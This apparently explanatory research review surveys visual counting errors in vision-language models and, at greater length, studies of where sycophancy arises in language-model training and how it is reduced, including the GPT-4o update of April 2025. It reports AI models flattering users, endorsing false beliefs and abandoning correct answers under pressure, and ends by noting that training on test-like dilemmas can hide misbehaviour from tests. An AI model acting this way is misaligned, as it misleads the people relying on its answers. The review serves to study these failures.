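To separate the two, the researchers removed the background from the pictures. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers matching the usual number fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Removing the grass around a puma doesn't add information about its legs, so models that couldn't see five legs should have kept miscounting them. The improvement suggests that the background had been pushing the models towards the familiar answer.

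The test is imperfect because, for animals, the researchers also cropped the picture to the legs, which may have made them easier to count. Correct answers rose only about half as much as the usual answers fell, so many of the models that stopped answering "four" evidently gave another wrong number.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) turned the animal pictures upside down and replaced the word "animal" in the question with "ITEM". These changes left every leg in view at the same size, yet accuracy rose from 3.6% to 22.2%. Unfamiliarity alone therefore helps, although most answers were still wrong.

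Vo and colleagues looked for the missing leg inside a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. They fitted linear probes to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals at three stages of processing, and repeated the test with plain drawings of four or five rectangles:

| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after the projector | 91.2% | 98.4% |
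| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a probe on its last layer could still tell them apart from the four-legged ones. This looks like an expression failure, similar to when a language model miscounts a list but a probe can still read the correct count. However, the five-legged animals were edited from pictures of four-legged ones, so the probe may have partly detected traces of the editing. The model also did poorly on rectangles, which have no usual number, so a prior toward familiar counts can't be its only problem.

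The mix of causes varies between models, as a test with hints in the prompt showed. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and o4-mini two labelled example pictures, one normal and one altered, and told them that the animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. o4-mini gave the animal's usual number of legs in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but its accuracy reached only 8.3% because it still couldn't count the legs.

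### Small counts in matched pairs

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects. The pictures in each pair differ only in the number of one feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The researchers kept most of the counts small so that counting itself would rarely be the difficulty. For each question, the models had to choose one of four answers without reasoning first.

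People answered correctly for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. These figures come from majority votes among 25 screened participants, so a single person would probably do slightly worse. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored highest on altered pictures, at 64.6%.

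Of the models' wrong answers, 77% were the usual number. One of the three wrong options was the usual number, so random mistakes would have matched it about a third of the time. When the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options, about 74% of the errors matched it.

Models had much more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones, giving the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed and 22–36% of those with parts added.

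Alzahrani and colleagues then looked for the trigger. Replacing a specific name in the question, such as "parrot", with "animal" made almost no difference, so the models must have been recognising the parrot from the picture. The researchers also tried four ways to make the models rely more on what was visible:

| Change | Models tested | Gain in accuracy (points) | Fall in usual answers (points) |
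|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Warning that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Letting the model reason first | 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Increasing attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The last change acts inside the network. When models answered correctly, they had paid more attention to the relevant parts, by 35% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% in Gemma 3 4B. This is only a correlation, because some extra ears may be both more conspicuous and easier to count. The researchers therefore intervened by adding log α to the attention scores of those parts in selected attention heads, which multiplies their weight by α before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. With α = 3, a part that had received 10% of a head's attention would receive:

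(3 × 0.10) / (3 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 25%

The intervention added no information to the picture, so the gain shows that the models had been underusing some of the information already there. But the gain was small, even though people had marked the relevant parts by hand and the researchers reported the best of 12 settings for each model. None of the four changes closed even a tenth of the 48-point gap between models and people. Too little attention explains at most a small part of that gap, and these experiments don't show what explains the rest.

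Blurring also helped far less than removing the background did in the earlier study. This may be because the two studies used different pictures and models, and because a sharp wing or paw can still reveal the animal when everything around it is blurred. Even so, the difference is a reason not to treat 21 points as the general size of the effect.

### Whether training on altered pictures would carry over

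Pictures of five-legged animals are rare, so the failure could come from having too few of them in the training data. A developer could investigate this by fine-tuning a model on altered pictures of some things and testing it on altered pictures of others. If training on five-legged dogs also helped with six-wheeled cars, the model would have learned something general about relying on the picture. The test would also need ordinary and three-legged dogs, because a model could get every five-legged dog right by always answering "five".

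Vo and colleagues, Alzahrani and colleagues, and Alam didn't run this experiment, so their results don't establish whether the gain would carry over. Some of their findings do provide indirect evidence.

Alam trained models on board games instead of altered pictures. The models saw a finished game and had to name the winner under the standard rule or a reversed one, such as noughts and crosses in which three in a row loses. Before this training, 14 models averaged 67.1% under the standard rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones on the same boards. When nonsense words replaced "winner" and "loser", the scores were 65.4% and 63.1%, so the familiar words had caused much of the difficulty with reversed rules.

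Training on one rule improved performance under that rule but worsened it under the opposite one. Training on both rules together improved performance more broadly. If altered pictures work the same way, training only on five-legged animals might replace one fixed answer with another, and mixing ordinary and altered pictures would be safer.

Practice at ordinary counting may carry over better. Vo and colleagues tested three models whose training had included counting or pointing at objects. On altered animals, Moondream-2B scored 74.4% and two versions of Molmo scored 45.8% and 48.9%, compared with 2.1% for the five leading models. The three models' training data probably contained few five-legged animals, which suggests that they had learned to count what a picture shows. The benefit was uneven, though, as Moondream-2B scored 1.8% on altered game boards, while the smaller Molmo scored 60.7%.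 The three models also differ from the leading ones in many other ways, so counting practice may not explain the whole gap.

### Scores of newer models

Newer models do much better on VLMBias. GPT-5 scored 30.7% when Vo and colleagues tested it. ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, which compares the company's own models with competitors, also gives scores on CountBench, a test of ordinary counting. The table adds results that ByteDance published after upgrading one of its models in April 2026:

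| Model | VLMBias | CountBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8% | not listed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1% | not listed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | not listed |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% | 95.5% |
| Seed2.0 Lite (April) | 80.6% | not listed |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 counted ordinary objects well but failed on most altered pictures. Some models further down the table scored higher, so the failure isn't a fixed limit of vision-language models. ByteDance doesn't explain its models' gains, which could come from better vision, more reasoning or training on similar pictures. VLMBias has been public since 2025, so developers may have trained on it, deliberately or not. Models released since these tests may score even higher.

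### When the usual answer is the right one

Relying on the usual number is often sensible, because real animals seldom have five legs. Suppose a model's eyesight is right 95% of the time, and one animal picture in 10,000 shows a fifth leg (both numbers are invented). When the model seems to see five legs, the chance that they are really there is:

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.2%

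The model should answer "four", because nearly all of its detections of a fifth leg would be wrong. Training away this tendency could make the model worse on ordinary photographs.

By the same calculation, if one picture in ten is altered, the chance rises to 68% and "five" becomes the better answer. A model that weighed the evidence this way should respond strongly to a warning about altered pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues didn't tell the models how many pictures were altered, but the average gain from their warning was only 4.3 points. The models appear to apply the usual number too rigidly for this defence to account for most of their errors.

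These errors matter most in work that depends on spotting exceptions. A factory inspector looks for the rare item with a missing bolt, and the models in CounterCount overlooked missing parts more often than any other kind of change. A model could achieve high overall accuracy by correctly approving nearly every good item and still be useless for finding faults.

Medical images pose a similar risk. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on altered pictures, including brain scans. MRI scanners can produce several types of image of the same brain, and the researchers replaced the tumour area in one type with the same area from another. A model that judged the scan by its overall appearance would miss the mismatch. Across the whole test, which also covered everyday objects and other subjects, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original pictures to 46.7%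 on altered ones. The prompts deliberately reminded the models of what is usual, which makes the test harder than most real questions. Spotting a mismatch is also a different task from diagnosis.

Sun and colleagues also gave the models cropped or enlarged views of the altered area. These views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. An inspection system that zooms in on each part may therefore still report what the part usually looks like.

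## Where in training sycophancy arises

A vision-language model that miscounts a puma's legs relies more on what is usually true than on what the picture shows. Similarly, a sycophantic chat assistant prioritizes agreeing with or flattering the user over accuracy or sound advice.

Sycophancy takes at least three forms. In deference, a claim in the prompt changes the model's answer, as when a user writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney" before asking for the capital. In capitulation, the model correctly answers "Canberra" but drops that answer when the user objects. Flattery can occur without a factual question, as when a model praises a weak short story or reassures someone who has treated a friend badly.

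These forms can differ inside the model as well. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a user's hint and a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation shift a model's activations in different directions. A single sycophancy score can therefore hide where each form comes from.

### Raters who prefer agreement

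According to the usual explanation, raters favour agreement, and preference training passes that bias on to the assistant.

Much of the evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by Sharma and colleagues. They found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose in preference data from Anthropic, according to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

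Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divided the possible responses into those that endorse it and those that don't. RLHF typically tries to raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it started. The ideal solution to this trade-off is:

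new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

A larger β means that training pushes harder for reward.

Suppose a model endorses a certain false belief in 20% of its responses, and raters choose an endorsing response over a correcting one 55% of the time. The standard reward model converts that 55% into a reward difference of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If all endorsing responses get the same reward, and all correcting responses do too, training has this effect:

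| β | Responses that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

A slight preference among raters can thus produce a strongly sycophantic model. But the result also depends on how sycophantic the model was before training, because the mechanism amplifies existing sycophancy. If the model had endorsed the belief only 0.1% of the time, training with a β of 10 would have raised that to 0.7%.

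When rewards vary within each group, the exact condition is that the average of exp(β × reward) is higher for endorsing responses than for correcting ones. The averages are over the responses the starting model would give. For a small enough β, comparing the average rewards is sufficient. With a large β, a few endorsing responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the result.

Shapira and colleagues also prove that endorsing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing the endorsing response over the correcting one is positive. This holds if the reward model's formula can fit the raters' choices.

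Weak training can make a model less sycophantic even when raters choose agreement most of the time. For example, if raters compare each of ten endorsing responses with the same correction, they might prefer nine of them to the correction by 60% to 40% but reject the tenth by 99% to 1%. They would choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds would be about −0.09, so weak training would reduce sycophancy.

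The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any scoring rule, and training that reaches the ideal solution. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses received a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of these prompts.

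They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it also means the reward favoured correction on most prompts. Preference training could therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

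It is less clear why raters would favour agreement. They may find it more supportive, or share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is worse when people rate responses to their own prompts, but did not test this.

### Three model families at every stage

If raters were the main source of sycophancy, most of it should appear during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three model families whose developers had released copies from each training stage. One of them, Tülu 3, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, and the other two have their own base models.

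The researchers used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model changes a correct answer about mathematics or medicine to an incorrect one after reading an argument for a wrong answer. In an opinion test, the model reads a description of a user's background and views and then has to take a side, so a neutral model would score about 50%. ELEPHANT measures flattery broadly, including whether a model reassures the user, avoids direct advice or accepts a questionable assumption.

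| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
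| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The average change across all nine, including those where the score fell, was 0.3 points.

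The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training, because a neutral model would score 50% on the opinion test, not zero. Tülu 3's opinion score rose 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and more than a third of that increase (7.2 points) came from preference training. OLMo 3's largest increase on this test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during its final round of reinforcement learning.

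Some changes within ELEPHANT were also larger than the averages show. One part of the benchmark uses posts by people whom other readers judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of emotional validation in response to these posts from 74.0% to 87.6%, but lowered Tülu 3's from 55.6% to 51.1%.

Even so, flattery generally rose most during supervised fine-tuning. Among OLMo 3's coherent responses to requests for advice, the share that validated the user's feelings rose from 47% in the base model to 84% after fine-tuning. Human responses did so 19% of the time. The base model's figure is less reliable because only 36% of its responses were coherent and relevant.

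Yang and colleagues looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction linked to it in each final model's activations, then measured how strongly training examples activated that direction. Average activation was broadly similar for examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning.

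This is weak evidence that the fine-tuning examples taught sycophancy. A typical example in OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset was an arithmetic problem about a farmer weighing his cattle. The direction may partly reflect a personal or cheerful style.

The results also don't rule out human raters as a source of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data was written by other AI models that had already been through preference training. Their responses could have carried over a human preference for agreement, so sycophancy may not have originated at the stage where it appears.

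### Gap, push and flip

How often a model changes its answer depends both on how strongly a suggestion influences it and on how firmly it held the answer. Yao and colleagues separate the two using the probabilities that a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question:

gap = log p(model's original answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

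A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice. This requires a push at least as large as the original gap. In this invented example, the same suggestion has a push of 1.5 on two questions:

| | Loosely held answer | Firmly held answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the suggested answer | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gap before the suggestion | 0.51 | 2.08 |
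| Gap after the suggestion | −0.99 | 0.58 |
| Result | Flips | Does not flip |

The suggestion has the same influence in both cases, but it changes only the answer that had a small lead. Even an influence larger than the gap between the original and suggested answers does not guarantee a switch to the suggested one, because a third option could overtake both.

Yao and colleagues tested four base models and nine of their descendants, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training after the base stage widened the typical gap between a model's top two answers by a factor of 2 to 20. When the prompt included "I think the answer is B", the later models therefore tended to change their answers less often than their base models, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard.

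A developer who tracked only flips could mistake this greater firmness for resistance to influence. A firm model's wrong answers would also be harder to change, even when a user correctly points out a mistake in the prompt.

### Deference in base models

All four base models deferred to claims in the prompt, and they ranked sources in much the same order as the released models trained from them. For example, a professor's claim generally had more influence than one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each of five pairs of base and released models on each of four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same source had more influence before and after the later training.

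Part of the effect has little to do with trust. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, but it had 50% to 100% of the effect of a professor's claim. In the base models, a claim from the professor or the user raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by only about 1 more than a bare mention did, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In three of the five released models, this difference grew to between 2 and 4. Pretraining therefore produced the ranking, but later training often strengthened it.

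Some deference is reasonable, because a professor's view is evidence about the right answer. A model that learns to predict text will probably learn to use such evidence. Deference becomes sycophancy when the model abandons a better-supported answer because of a weak claim.

The ability to imitate a sycophant also appears early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found a direction for sycophancy in OLMo 3's activations within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding this direction to the finished assistant's activations made the assistant more sycophantic. They found the direction by having the base model continue descriptions of sycophantic characters, so the result shows that the model could portray such a character, not that it was sycophantic by default.

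### Capitulation after pretraining

Objections had a different effect. After a model answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They grouped the questions into fifths by how firmly the model held its answer. One of the four base models stopped giving usable answers after the objection. The other three dropped almost none of their correct answers in the firmest group and at most 20% in each of the others, except that Qwen2.5 dropped more in its two least firm groups.

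The released assistants dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. When answers were equally firm, every later model gave in more often than its base model. This is good evidence that the later training taught the models to give in to a bare objection.

The training stages that increased sycophancy differed between model families. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, capitulation increased at every stage after the base model.

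The assistants were much more likely to change their answers when the user named an alternative. Putting "I think the answer is B" before the question flipped between 12% and 52% of the later models' correct answers, while sending it as a reply to the model's answer flipped between 61% and 100%. In most model families, greater certainty offered little protection, and OLMo 2 changed all of its most certain answers at each stage after the base model. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence should be harder to sway when it is more certain.

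Qwen2.5's released assistant did better. It changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did, though it changed nearly all of its least firm ones. The Llama 3.1 base model changed its answer about half the time, however firm the answer was. So base models mostly kept their answers when an objection offered no alternative, but not always when it named another answer.

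### Why the studies seem to conflict

Yang and colleagues found that base models often yielded, while Yao and colleagues found that they mostly kept their answers. Both studies tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. A bare objection, at any level of firmness, made the model give up no more than 20% of its correct answers. When the objection named a wrong answer, the model switched about half the time. The rebuttals in Yang and colleagues' version of SycEval changed 59% of its correct answers to incorrect ones.

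Each of those rebuttals named an answer. Some only asserted it, while others added a claim of expertise, an invented explanation or a fake citation. Half of them came before the question, so they tested deference to a suggested answer rather than capitulation after the model had given its own. When a rebuttal came after a base model's answer, the prompt ended with the words "Revised Answer:", which are a cue for a model that continues text to write a different answer.

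The same base model also changed 65% of its incorrect answers to correct ones when the rebuttal argued for the right answer. It seems to have followed whichever answer the text argued for, largely regardless of whether it was true. A base model's high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that it tries to please the user.

The wording of the objection also helps explain the disagreement about preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 with 11 objections that named no alternative answer. The model gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. On SycEval, where the user names an answer, its score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The fine-tuned model already yielded so often to a named answer that its score had less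 room to rise.

All three studies found that preference training made Tülu 3 yield less to objections. The opposite result for OLMo 3 therefore can't be a general effect of preference training.

Two studies still conflict on whether base models defer less than the assistants trained from them. Gupta and colleagues put misleading cues in prompts and found that four of five base models changed at most 4% as many answers as their assistant versions did. Yao and colleagues found that base models changed their answers more often than their descendants when the cue was a user's claim, even though the two studies share several models. Part of the disagreement may arise because Gupta and colleagues combined seven types of cue, most of which were not user claims, and compared the number of changed answers rather than the rate. Gupta and colleagues' activation measurements give some support to the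 view that deference begins before assistant training, since a user's suggested answer left a much clearer trace in the base models than the other cues did.

### Preference data without sycophantic examples

OLMo 3's preference data also shows that preference training can increase sycophancy even when the data doesn't reward agreement. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was better overall but gave in to objections 22.5 times as often.

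When Blank and colleagues trained the fine-tuned OLMo 3 on only these pairs, its capitulation rate rose from 12% to 35%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%. They repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of models and found that the ratio of the two models' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

Only 11 of about 260,000 response pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model sycophantically abandoning a right answer. When just one of the two responses endorsed a user's false belief, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would have favoured correcting the user, so the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe probably isn't what made OLMo 3 more sycophantic.

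A more likely explanation starts from what the comparisons have in common. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is:

reward = log p(response from the preferred model) − log p(response from the rejected model)

Training on this reward makes a model more like Qwen3-32B and less like Qwen3-0.6B in many ways, including a greater tendency to give in. The contrast between the two models seems to matter, because supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase.

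The same method had a similar effect on Tülu 3. When Blank and colleagues rewrote its preference data using the two Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled during preference training instead of falling slightly. Which models write the data can therefore determine whether preference training raises or lowers sycophancy. A developer who searched the data for sycophantic responses would find little to remove, and discarding the 60,000 most suspicious pairs barely helped.

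### What this implies for larger models

The stage-by-stage results come mainly from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues also measured gap and push in models with up to 72 billion. A user's claim pushed larger models no less than smaller ones, and assistants remained much firmer than base models. But these checks covered only deference, so they don't show whether capitulation in larger models also begins after pretraining.

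A model's size can change how later training affects sycophancy. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested how claims in the prompt affected 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Training as an assistant made some small models easier to mislead but usually made large ones harder to mislead. Larger models were firmer with or without this training, but larger assistants were also less sensitive to pressure, while larger base models were slightly more sensitive. An experiment on a small model could therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong for a large one.

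Yao and colleagues report that older studies of larger base models disagree. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models with at least 62 billion parameters, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) reran one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

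A much larger model probably also learns some deference during pretraining, since Yao and colleagues found it in every base model they tested and it did not weaken as models got larger. How much each later stage adds is harder to predict, because it depends on the training recipe even among small models, and the companies with the largest models rarely release copies from each stage.

The line between pretraining and later training may also be less clear in newer models. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen2.5 was the only base model that flipped as readily as an assistant. Its developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the exception, although they could not test it. If they are right, a base model can pick up an assistant's sycophancy before its own assistant training begins.

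## Training against sycophancy and how far its effect extends

Sycophancy can enter a model at several stages of training. Researchers have tried to remove it by writing new training examples, retraining a small part of the network, or changing the reward. The methods with published measurements worked well on the form of sycophancy they targeted but much less well on other forms.

### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

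Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on claims whose truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. A program built the claims from 17 public datasets of labelled text. For example, the film review "this movie is great", labelled as positive, could become the true claim that the review is positive or the false claim that it isn't. The program then added an invented user, such as a 69-year-old professor of linguistics, who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random. The model had to say whether it agreed with the claim.

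The user was right only about half the time, so a model couldn't lower its loss by following the user's opinion and had to judge the claim on its own. If it couldn't, the correct answers would look random and it might learn to guess. The researchers therefore removed every claim that a model had misjudged when no user gave an opinion. A 62-billion-parameter model was nearly perfect on a later test with this filter but behaved erratically without it.

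That test used absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, endorsed by a user who claimed to be a professor of mathematics. Before training against sycophancy, the models tended to agree with the user, although all but the smallest rejected nearly every sum when no one endorsed it. After the training, the three larger models rejected nearly every sum despite the endorsement. The training examples contained no arithmetic, so the effect had extended to a new subject. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every wrong sum.

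The repair had less effect on questions without a right answer. When users described their views on politics, philosophy or language research, the repaired models repeated those views 4.7% to 10.0% less often. For the smallest model the reduction was 8.8%, about a third of the 26.0% increase that the original instruction tuning had caused. The reduction was largest for questions about language research, whose prompts resembled the training template. After about 1,000 training steps, the models gradually began to repeat users' opinions more often again.

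### Retraining a few attention heads

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied models' tendency to give in when a user objects. They suspected that a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to draw on, caused most of this behavior.

To find these heads, the researchers ran a model on the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and on a similar message in which the user agreed. They then copied the output of one head from the second run into the first and measured how much less likely the model became to begin its reply with "Apologies" instead of "Yes". Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. When they replaced the outputs of the most influential heads with average values, Llama 2 13B apologised 18% of the time instead of 100%.

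They then retrained 64 of these heads, about 1.3% of the model's weights, on conversations in which an assistant defended its right answers and corrected its wrong ones. The table compares this with other ways of training on conversations of the same kind:

| Llama 2 13B | Right answers kept after an objection | Arithmetic word problems solved | Answers matching the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
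| Original model | 18.9% | 33.9% | 83.5% |
| All weights retrained | 84.1% | 25.3% | 80.7% |
| 64 selected heads | 86.7% | 35.5% | 81.3% |
| 64 random heads | 74.1% | not listed | not listed |
| Low-rank adapter | 79.7% | 37.9% | not listed |

Retraining 64 random heads produced most of the same gain, so the conversations evidently mattered more than the choice of heads. Retraining all the weights made the model worse at arithmetic, but a low-rank adapter avoided this without anyone having to find the responsible heads.

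The last column shows that the improvement barely carried over to opinion questions. The share of right answers that the model kept rose by 68 percentage points, while the share of its answers that matched the user's opinion fell by only about 2. Most of the questions behind the 68-point gain came from the same datasets as the training conversations, but the opinion questions came from a different benchmark. A developer who measured only capitulation would have concluded that sycophancy was mostly gone.

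### Penalties on the reward

A third kind of repair changes what preference training rewards. Shapira and colleagues, who worked out how a slight preference for agreement among raters can grow during RLHF, also derived a correction. It subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (1 if the response endorses the false belief, 0 otherwise)

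λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(E₁/E₀)

Here β is how strongly training optimizes for reward. E₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's endorsing responses, and E₀ is the same average over its correcting responses.

In the previous section's example, training with a β of 10 raised the share of endorsing responses from 20% to 65%. For that case, the formula gives a λ of 0.20. With this λ, the penalty cancels the reward advantage from the raters' slight preference, so the share stays at 20%.

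Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't endorse the false belief more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. Training can still favour clearer or more helpful responses, because the penalty doesn't change the ranking within the group of responses that endorse the belief or within the group that correct it.

Shapira and colleagues left testing the correction to future work, so its benefit has not yet been measured. They cite an earlier test of a simpler penalty, in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and then choosing the highest-scoring of several responses.

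Even a perfect correction would only stop preference training from adding sycophancy. On the SycEval benchmark, for example, OLMo 3 already gave in so often after supervised fine-tuning that preventing the small rise during preference training would have changed little.

The penalty also requires a program that can recognise both agreement and false beliefs. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a response can endorse a belief by what it leaves out. The model may therefore learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the program misses. If the program mistakes a true belief for a false one, training will penalise the model for agreeing with a user who is right.

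### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of a changed reward, sycophancy got worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

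For example, suppose the main signal favours a correcting response by 0.3 and user ratings favour an agreeable one by 0.5. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the correcting response wins by 0.14. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the agreeable response wins by 0.02, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem partly because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which responses they preferred and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it, but ratings of this kind were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would do well on them.

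Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive results from users, and later called that decision wrong.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the new behaviour but did not show which change had caused it, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates the changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with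 a model's behaviour could now block a launch.

### Rates in recent open models

Sycophancy remains common in at least some recent models. In the November 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, the finished versions of the three open models still abandoned many right answers under pressure and took the user's side on more than 90% of opinion questions.

These models are small, so their rates are a poor guide to the largest commercial assistants. The test of whether they kept their right answers was also severe, because another AI model, GPT-5.5, argued increasingly forcefully for the wrong ones. Most users who doubt an answer probably push less hard.

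### Why a repair may hold only near its examples

A set of training conversations usually fits more than one rule. Those used by Chen and colleagues fit both the narrow rule "when a user questions a factual answer, keep it if it is right" and the broader rule "don't let the wish to please a user affect an answer". Both rules give the same responses in training, but only the broader one applies to a question about politics, which has no right answer. The small change on opinion questions suggests that the model learned something closer to the narrow rule.

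Adding any number of similar conversations wouldn't distinguish between the two rules. A developer would need examples where the rules lead to different responses, or a training method that favours the broader rule.

The clearest comparison of narrow and broad training concerns a different failure, Claude's misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on dilemmas like those in the test, it did better on the test but not in separate audits. They consider such training risky because it makes the test more likely to miss a problem that still exists elsewhere.

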